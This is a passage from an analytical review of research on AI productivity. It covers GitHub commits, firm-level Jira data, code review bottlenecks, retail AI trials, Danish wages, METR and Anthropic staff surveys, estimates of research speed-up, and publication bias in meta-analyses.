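- New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, but the growth began in 2024, before coding agents were common.
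- SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

The researchers could measure how much people used new products in all of these marketplaces except SourceForge. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly level on the App Store and the Play Store but fell on Chrome, where they had already been falling before agents arrived.

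A growing share of new products also had almost no audience. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On Chrome, the share of new extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps brought little benefit to consumers, even through niche products that suit a few people better. I think this goes too far. If the App Store shares apply to 50,000 new apps a month before and 100,000 after, the number that reached 10 ratings would have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. A few popular apps can also dominate total ratings, so the total could stay flat even if thousands of small apps are valuable to their users.

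The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether people hadn't had time to discover them. They had barely a year of data from the period with coding agents, and a good app may need more than three months to attract users. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, such as a script that saves an accounts department two hours a week, because it never appears in an app store.

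### Verbose code, commit habits and quality

Demirer and colleagues accept that AI's longer code may inflate their counts of lines and files but argue that it can't affect commits, pull requests or releases. They also found that average lines per commit didn't fall after adoption, which suggests developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. In a later version of *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) similarly found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those made by people alone.

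But commit length is a poor measure of how much work a commit contains if AI also makes code longer. Suppose a developer used to add a feature in one commit of 100 lines. With an agent, the same feature takes 400 lines, which the developer saves as two commits of 200. The number of commits and their length have both doubled, but the developer has added the same feature.

Commit habits may also have changed for other reasons. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes smaller, more frequent commits as increasingly normal. If that shift sped up during 2025, the year-earlier comparison would attribute some of it to agents. Demirer and colleagues point out that these extra commits and pull requests would make the shrinkage between lines of code and later stages look smaller than it is. This bias wouldn't weaken their argument about bottlenecks,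 but it would make the 109% figure too high.

They had no direct measure of code quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) measured it by following whole projects rather than individual developers. It used difference-in-differences to compare projects that began to receive pull requests from agents with similar projects that didn't.

In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, commits rose by 36% and the number of lines added rose by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, commits rose by only 3%, with a confidence interval from about 14% fewer to 23% more. If the first AI tool in a project brings most of the benefit, adding up the gains from successive generations of tools counts some of it twice. But the projects with AI editors were also more popular and received more pull requests, so a shortage of reviewers could explain their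 smaller gain.

Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18% in both groups, though the increase was statistically significant only in the projects new to AI. A complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to follow, rose by 35% in those projects and 43% in the projects that already used AI editors. These estimates adjust for project size, so they don't simply reflect more code. But in the projects that already used AI editors, complexity had begun to rise two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

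Agarwal and colleagues also included only projects with at least 10 pull requests from agents. This excludes teams that tried an agent once and gave up, so the reported gain in commits is probably too high an estimate for everyone who tries one.

Suproteem Sarkar's study of Cursor had more encouraging results on quality. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, organisations that used Cursor's agent by default merged 39% more pull requests than similar organisations that didn't, with no significant rise in the share of changes that developers soon had to undo. The study compared 24 organisations with only eight others, so a few unusual companies could have affected the 39% figure.

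The two findings on quality are compatible. Developers undo a change soon after merging it if it visibly breaks something. Code that works but is hard to understand doesn't get undone this way, and it causes problems later, when someone has to modify it. Demirer and colleagues followed adopters for 30 weeks, which is probably too short to see whether the extra code slows down later work.

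## Effects on firms' output, sales and pay

Companies keep most of their code and task lists private, so public GitHub records can't show whether coding agents help them finish more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses private records of this kind from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026.

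The records include data from Jira, a program teams use to list their work. Each entry, such as a bug to fix, is called an issue, and a whole project or feature is called an epic. An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product, so resolved issues are closer to finished software than commits are.

### More code than finished work

Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small pilots took, and that this had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. The estimates would still be too high if the firms that finished these steps quickly were also improving faster for other reasons.

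AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Neither kind of tool significantly increased the number of resolved issues or epics, and for agents the researchers could rule out a gain in output above 12%. These estimates are consistent with firms finishing 10% more work or no more than before, but not with finished work growing as fast as code.

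Counting issues would understate progress if teams put more work into each issue after adopting AI. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. Larger issues are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the predictions can miss extra testing or polish that nobody recorded.

The researchers revised the paper in November 2026 with five more months of data. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the new results. The August review figures in the table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI.

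| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, gains above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time to review a pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

With data to August, the new estimate for resolved issues is above the old ceiling of 12%, so that ceiling no longer holds. The two versions may still be compatible, because if "borderline" means that the confidence interval just touches zero, the new interval runs from about 0% to 27% and overlaps with the old one. Better agents, wider use or the change in the sample could each explain the higher estimate.

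Finished work still grew less than code. In the November version, the gain in resolved issues was about 38% of the gain in pull requests (13.7 ÷ 35.7). The interval is wide, so the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters.

### Why a firm's average is smaller than a user's gain

The 20% rise in commits is far below the cumulative gain of 140% that Demirer and colleagues found among individual developers with autocomplete and interactive agents. Chen and Stratton think their estimates are comparatively low because they date adoption by firm rather than by person. A firm's average includes developers who rarely or never open the tool, as does the estimated effect of access in a company trial.

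Commits across a firm would rise by 20% if 30% of developers used agents and each made 67% more commits, or if 80% used them and each made 25% more. We therefore can't use the firm's average to work out how much a typical user gains unless we also know how many people use the tool.

However, partial use can't explain why code grew faster than finished work, because both figures are averages over the same firms. Something must be holding up the extra code between writing and release.

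### The review bottleneck

After firms adopted agents, reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. The pull requests were not significantly larger, so size probably doesn't explain the increase.

Before agents, a firm whose developers submitted 100 pull requests a month would have had 13 sent back and 87 approved without changes. With agents, the developers would submit 123, and reviewers would send back about 31. Pull requests would rise by 23%, but those approved without changes would rise by only 6%, from 87 to 92. Those sent back may still go live, but only after more work by the developer and the reviewer.

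According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. But the number of pull requests rose by 23% and the number of comments on each rose by 35%, so total comments rose by 66%. If the number of staff stayed the same, the average reviewer wrote about 46% more comments. Nearly 80% of firms had also used AI review tools by March 2026, though these tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

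Adding reviewers is difficult because they need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes to their project, and this person had time to review them about once a week.

Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair. Stricter rules are another possible cause. The same junior engineer said the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. If many firms did this, reviewers may be sending back code they would once have accepted. Better models would produce fewer faulty drafts, but reviews could stay slow until companies trusted the models enough to relax the rules.

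The November version also estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. If 77.3% of the earlier coding labour produced 144% of the earlier lines, developers wrote 1.86 times as many lines per hour of coding. Even allowing for AI's longer code, a firm can code much faster while its output of finished software grows much less.

Some companies respond by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered a doubling of output, measured in merged pull requests. The gain took ten months to arrive. Developers merged about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the estimated effect grew as they used it more, reaching 1.5 times their output without AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved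 changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair didn't rise, which is reassuring about obvious faults but doesn't show that anyone still understands the code. Developers chose how heavily to use AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

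Review is unlikely to be the only constraint. Commenting on a preliminary version of the Harvard study, Jellyfish suggested that teams may also be waiting for decisions about what to build, or using the time they save to run extra tests and repair old code. It added that cautious companies often try AI on minor bugs and maintenance first, which limits the commercial benefit even if the work goes faster. Jellyfish isn't disinterested, since it supplied the data and has customers who want to know whether their AI tools are worth the money, but all of these explanations fit the results.

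### Higher sales without faster workers

A firm can also gain from AI even if its staff work no faster. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven randomized trials at a large online retailer that connects small sellers with customers in over 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to seven parts of its business, randomizing customers in six trials and products in one.

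| Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions before a purchase | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting customers' searches | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Writing product descriptions | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Advertising titles and marketing messages | No detectable effect on sales in at least one of the two |
| Helping sellers contest reversed card payments | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

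The gains came mainly from more people buying, while the average value of a purchase barely changed. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop and 50 of them spend $20 each. If a chatbot raises the number of buyers to 58 by answering visitors' questions, sales rise 16%, from $1,000 to $1,160, without any change in what employees do.

All seven trials took place at one company, with the same technical team, so differences between companies can't explain the range of effects. Fang and colleagues point to what the AI replaced. Before the chatbot, customers had no live help when deciding whether to buy, whereas the existing search system already used machine learning and could translate individual words. AI may add little when the method it replaces was nearly as good.

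Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 per customer per year. Product returns and customer ratings did not worsen, which makes it less likely that AI led customers to make purchases they regretted. But some of the extra sales may have replaced sales at other shops, in which case the retailer gained more than the economy did.

Managers had also chosen the uses they thought most promising, so the results probably overstate what AI would do in an average part of the business. One of the five researchers worked for the retailer during the project, and two others were its consultants.

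### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined whether the benefits of chatbots reach the people who use them. In late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

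Many respondents said chatbots saved them time. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, 28% of workers used one every day, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day, or over 12.5% of an eight-hour day.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours between AI users and non-users. The estimated effects were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The researchers also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large benefits, and no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

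These results concern pay and hours, not output. An employee who gets more done may not get a raise until the next pay negotiation, or the employer may keep the gain. Suppose chatbots had made Danish users 15% more productive, as the AI assistant did for the support staff in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A 2% raise would then give users 13% of the gain. The Danish results therefore rule out a large gain that mostly went to users, but not one that mostly went to employers or customers.

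Hours can stay the same for a similar reason. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used at least some of the time they saved for other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh concluded nearly the opposite about leisure on the job. People may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they relax at work. Recorded hours wouldn't fall whether workers spent the saved time on other tasks or on leisure at work.

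Chatbots also created work. About 35% of new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure its use followed the rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring pupils who used it. An experiment that times only the tool's users would not measure this extra work for others.

Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. Too few users changed occupation to affect the average. People often change jobs for better pay, so this difference doesn't show that AI raised their pay.

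Employment and total pay changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Chen and Stratton likewise found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted coding agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone was much less precise and is compatible with a fall of up to 13.8%.

Humlum and Vestergaard cite a similar finding from a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Many of the firms had adopted generative AI but reported little effect on employment or revenue per worker. These answers reflect what managers noticed, and a manager could easily overlook a gain of one or two per cent.

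### What the firm results contradict

A simple calculation shows how a large gain on a task can become almost invisible in a firm's accounts and payroll. Suppose AI halves the time for certain tasks:

- 40% of staff use AI, on tasks that fill a quarter of their working week. Total working time falls by 5% (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5).
- Half of the saved time produces work that gets stuck waiting for someone's approval. Finished output rises by about 2.5%.
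- The employer passes on a fifth of that gain to staff. Average pay rises by 0.5%.

With margins of error like those in the studies above, researchers would probably find no significant effect on this firm's output or pay, even though an experiment on the task itself would show that AI doubles output per hour.

Tasks that AI doesn't help with can even take longer. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, writes that this may happen when a company hasn't adapted its procedures to AI output. Adapting them takes time and can be costly at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data from 2017 and 2021 to study industrial AI in American manufacturing. They found that adopters lost productivity in the short run and gained later, with the losses concentrated among older businesses. Generative AI is a different technology and may not follow the same path, but a study that ends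 a year or two after adoption could miss later gains.

A company can't assume that 30% more code means 30% more finished software, because Chen and Stratton's August estimates rule that out for the average adopter up to March 2026. The Danish results contradict the idea that, by the end of 2024, users' pay had risen in line with the gains measured in experiments. Neither study contradicts the original measurements of how fast people wrote a press release or a web server.

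### Why national statistics can't settle the question

National productivity is usually measured as a country's output divided by total hours worked. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Humlum and Vestergaard see a parallel with AI.

If 40% of a country's workers use AI, save 5% of their time, and turn all of that time into extra output, national output per hour rises by about 2%. Spread over three years, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next because of recessions, changes in hiring and shifts between industries. Daron Acemoglu, whom Humlum and Vestergaard cite, forecasts a far smaller effect. He expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade to growth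 in total factor productivity, which also accounts for equipment and other capital.

One year's productivity figures therefore can't prove whether AI is working. There is also no version of the same economy without AI to compare it with.

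## What workers and AI companies report about their own gains

Workers can't observe how the same month would have gone without AI either. Someone who says AI has doubled their output knows roughly what they got done, but has to imagine what they would have done without AI, including which tasks they would have skipped. After a year of using a coding agent every day, they may barely remember how long the work used to take.

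### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only 7 months. METR asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

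| Question | What respondents had to estimate | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How much longer their tasks would have taken without AI | 3x |
| Value, in months | How many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's | 1.4x to 2x across the three value questions |
| Value, in copies | How many people just like them, but without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them | |
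| Value, as a fraction | What fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | |

A 3x speed gain means tasks take 67% less time, a larger saving than in any of the experiments with set tasks. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, which was then a year away.

METR expected the speed answers to be higher because of task substitution. It gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours of a 40-hour week, the speed gain is:

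(36 + 4 × 30) ÷ 40 = 3.9

But if the website is worth only as much as 8 hours of the person's ordinary work, the gain in value is (36 + 8) ÷ 40 = 1.1. The speed question therefore comes close to measuring Cunningham and Whitfill's uplift on new tasks.

METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't wider. One possible reason is that people often think about speed even when asked about value, which would make their value answers too high as well.

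### How METR checked the answers

The questions about months and fractions should give matching answers, because someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work would have produced about half the value in one month. However, the two sets of answers differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher numbers for copies than for months, because several people can't divide one person's job perfectly between them, but the answers didn't clearly show this.

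METR also looked for signs of careless answers, such as working time that added up to at least 150%, or speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions. Only about a third of respondents had none of these problems, and METR removed 10 of the original 359 for having too many. The answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, so most people seem to have had a fairly stable opinion of their own gains, though that opinion can still be wrong.

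Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Response rates were much higher among METR's staff and their professional contacts. People who finished a long survey about AI may have had unusually strong views on it or unusually large gains from it. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with less interest in the subject.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more realistic. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or done work that AI helps with less.

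Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and METR reviewed their answers in detail. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions didn't match what it knew about agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

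### Time savings estimated by Claude

A company that runs a chatbot can study its conversations instead of surveying users. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI and that its help cut this by about 80%, which would be a fivefold gain in output per hour.

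This method replaces the user's guess with the model's. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times, giving it only each task's title and description. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. On a logarithmic scale, the developers did considerably better, at 0.67 against Claude's 0.46. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

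The test measured how well Claude can estimate the length of a task, but not the time people spend with AI. Claude can't see what users do after they leave the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving is 47%. Users also probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help.

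Anthropic acknowledges that randomized trials have usually found smaller time savings, and lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%. But the 26% and 14% match the published gains in output, not time savings, from the Copilot trials and an early draft of the customer support study. Those gains are equivalent to time savings of 21% and 12%, so both results are further below Claude's 80% than the listed figures are.

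METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied the same ratio of estimated times to coding agents for each person and each day. Messages that one agent writes to another can look as if a person typed them, which makes it harder to estimate how long the person was working.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers answered questions about their use of Claude (Anthropic, 2025). They reported an average productivity gain of 50% and remembered a gain of 20% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of their work in which they used Claude rose from 28% to 59%.

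Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered bands such as "20-40% more done in the same time". The top band was anything over 100%, so someone who had tripled their output gave the same answer as someone who had multiplied it by ten. The average therefore depends on the number Anthropic assigned to each band. The first question asked for the respondent's name, which may have discouraged employees from reporting that their company's main product didn't help them.

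Anthropic also reports that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code, which it says roughly matches the survey. But staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, such as building dashboards or tidying up old code. Pull requests for such work count as much as any others, even if the work is worth less.

Some people said they spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to fix its code or work out what it did. Others kept going with problems they would once have abandoned, so for them the extra time could be a sign that Claude was useful.

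Anthropic argues that its staff may have avoided the slowdown METR measured because they don't delegate the kinds of tasks AI did badly on in that trial, such as those that require a lot of unwritten knowledge. This is possible, but METR's developers were also free to work without AI on any task, and they often used it when it slowed them down.

By March 2026, staff were reporting much larger gains. The median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the work people take on because AI makes it easy. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not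 have thought carefully about the possible biases.

Anthropic also gave a cautious estimate in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. It estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's overall progress, because testing promising ideas also takes a lot of computing power. In the first weeks of use, several employees said that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

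Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, objected that "4x" could mean several things:

- Employees' current tasks would take four times as long without AI.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.

The third is a much stronger claim than the second, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some work can't be divided. It is also stronger than the first if people have taken on low-value tasks because of AI. Greenblatt's rough guess for the third was 1.55x. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Another suggestion was to survey employees who clearly understand the different definitions, even if they aren't a representative sample.

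Anthropic shared with METR the questions from an internal survey on model use and details of how it had followed up with participants, but did not make them public. It shared them for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's most striking figure is based on a count of code rather than on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as they had before coding agents. (*When AI builds itself* gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Fortune (2026) notes that the company published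 the figure while preparing to sell shares to the public, when evidence of rapid progress could help it attract investors.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out in July 2026 what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa wanted to know the gain in the value of everything a researcher produces, where a gain of 2x is as useful as doing all of one's work twice as fast. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that:

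- researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI
- a line of code is worth as much as it used to be
- AI doesn't help with anything except code
- researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most value.

Kwa then uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. When β is 0.5, this is the square-root formula from the earlier example of a worker who divides the day between design and coding. If the amount of code rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

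Kwa repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution, because code may be a poor substitute for other work (low elasticity) or a good one (high elasticity).

| Elasticity | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Research gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column barely changes because every row has to account for the same eightfold increase. If extra code is of little use, researchers spend less time coding and more time on other work, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made coding extremely fast. If extra code is very useful, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the increase.

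AI may also speed up work on unimportant code much more than work on important code. Allowing for this lowers the result to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5x.

Kwa assumes throughout that researchers spend half their time coding, and says that a fuller analysis should vary this share. The estimated gain depends heavily on it. If researchers had spent a third of their time on code, the first formula would give a gain of 2x (the cube root of 8), and a smaller share would give a smaller gain.

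The line count is an even bigger weakness. In METR's first trial, ten developers did tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same job, Anthropic's real increase is 4.4x. The gain for research then falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x once Kwa allows for the difference between important and unimportant code.

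Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. According to Anthropic's data, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem to write much longer code than earlier ones. This argument about length is reasonable, but people may also have used the newer models to write more code of little value. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who built a web page for watching their agents, or redid a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may also write more code than is useful because they enjoy it, which would violate the assumption that they make the best use of their time.

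Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, agreed that a 2x gain was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on one number. Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave an increase of roughly 2.5x. Kwa's first formula then gives a gain of about 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview. Rush was also less sure that the figure covers the right group. It is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so it may not describe a typical researcher.

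Demirer and colleagues' results also support Rush's caution. Developers who adopted interactive agents wrote 8.4 times as many lines of code but had only 20% more releases. Most of them weren't AI researchers, but their results show that lines of code can increase far more than finished work.

Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its overall progress has less than doubled, because progress also depends on computing power. Using a formula from Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that a 2.83x gain for researchers would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of 1.77 (2.83^0.55). In July 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

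### Do surveys overstate gains, or do trials miss them?

METR's 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Developers in that trial overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. The new survey's median answer for March 2025, 1.3x, is close to what those developers believed at the time, so the survey may contain the same error.

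After the trial, the developers thought AI had raised their output per hour to 1.25 times its level without AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they had overestimated by a factor of 1.49. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their reported value gains of 1.4x to 2x would be corrected to between 0.94x and 1.34x. This correction is rough because it comes from 16 people working on projects they knew extremely well, and the true factor could be quite different in 2026.

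Trials can miss the people who gain most. Developers who refused to give up AI for METR's later trial could still answer a survey. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, a user would reach 50 hours of practice in two and a half weeks, while hardly anyone in METR's first trial had that much practice with Cursor. Someone who has rearranged their whole job around agents may have gains that a trial of less committed users can't detect.

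Surveys are also hard to compare with experiments because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys come from 2025 or later. If a trial of autocomplete in 2023 found a 26% gain and users of agents in 2026 report a 100% gain, the difference could come from exaggeration, better tools or a different group of people. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the participants in a trial about the same tasks and tools that the trial measured, as METR did in 2025.

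The evidence that reported gains are exaggerated is stronger because it includes a direct measurement. The absence of heavy users is a good reason to think recent trials understate the gains, but it doesn't show whether any particular survey answer is right.

### Trends, uses and willingness to pay

A biased survey can still measure change if the bias stays the same. If people always overestimate by half, a rise from 1.3x to 2x would mean the true gain had grown by 54%. But METR's respondents gave both answers in the same sitting, and people impressed by today's agents may remember the old tools as worse than they were. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether they really report 2.5x in 2027. We can't read Anthropic's rise from 1.5x in August 2025 to 4x in March 2026 as a trend, because the question and the respondents both changed.

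People can probably report what they use AI for more accurately than how much time it saves, because estimating time saved requires imagining the same work without AI. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 55% of staff used Claude daily to find and fix errors, and 42% to understand existing code. They reported the smallest gains for design and planning. They preferred to delegate work that was easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

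Surveys can also reveal benefits that measurements of task time would miss. The Decoder's *Claude survey* describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users. Among those who mentioned a specific effect on their productivity, 48% named being able to do new kinds of work as the main benefit, and 40% named speed. The sample includes only people who already use Claude, so it probably leaves out many who tried it and gave up.

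METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This happens to match the lowest median gain in value. Someone whose work is worth 1.4 times as much with AI would lose 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, of its value without it. But employees don't receive the full value of their work, so one might expect them to offer much less. They may also be willing to pay for easier or more enjoyable days.

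The answers varied widely, and some people said they would give up more than their entire estimated salary, though nobody actually had to pay. METR had Claude estimate the salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and checked only some of the estimates. METR suggests that a future survey could make the choice real by taking away some participants' AI tools for a month.

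## Funding, publication and pooled estimates

Averaging the results of many studies should give a more reliable answer than any single study, because chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. This works only if the available studies are a fair sample of all the studies researchers ran. If journals reject studies that found no effect, or researchers don't write them up, the average will be too high however many studies it includes. Statisticians call this publication bias.

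### How honest studies can add up to a wrong average

Suppose AI raises output by 10%, and 100 teams each measure the gain with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A result is significantly positive at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 19.6%, which is nearly twice the true gain. About 17 of the 100 teams will get such a result by luck. On average, their results will be:

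true gain + standard error × φ(c) ÷ [1 − Φ(c)], where c = 1.96 − (true gain ÷ standard error)

Here φ(c) is the height of the normal bell curve at c, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area under the curve above c. In this example c is 0.96, the height is 0.252 and the area is 0.169, so the average is 10 + 10 × 1.49, or 25%. If only these 17 teams publish, AI will seem to raise output by 25%, even if every paper is honest and competent.

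The size of the error depends on how precise the studies are. The true gain is 10% in every row of this table.

| Standard error (points) | Smallest significantly positive result | Share of studies that reach it | Average of those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | Over 99% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 52% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| 20 | 39% | 7% | 48% |

Even if a fifth of the non-significant results in the third row are published along with all the significant ones, the published average is still 16%.

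The three company trials of GitHub Copilot found a gain of 26.1% with a standard error of 10.3 points. This result looks just like one of the 17 lucky results, but it would look the same if the true gain were 26%. A single result can't show whether similar studies with weaker results went unpublished. A large collection can provide some evidence, because under publication bias imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as in the last column of the table.

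### A pooled estimate of 17%

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) reviews 45 studies of writing, coding, legal work, advertising and other tasks. Both researchers work at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They could express the results of 41 studies as percentage changes, which gave them 1,161 estimates, 83% of them positive.

The median estimate was 14.7% and the mean was 26.2%. In the 20 studies whose abstracts gave a percentage, the average was about 33%. Abstracts may therefore feature a study's larger results, but studies with large effects may also be more likely to report a percentage there.

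The pooled figure depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 26.2% |
| More weight for precise estimates, assuming that the true effect is the same everywhere | 1.5% |
| The true effect can vary | 18.9% |
| The true effect can vary, and estimates from the same study resemble one another | 16.7% |
| The same, corrected for publication bias using the standard error | 7.4% |
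| The same, corrected using the square of the standard error | 16.7% |

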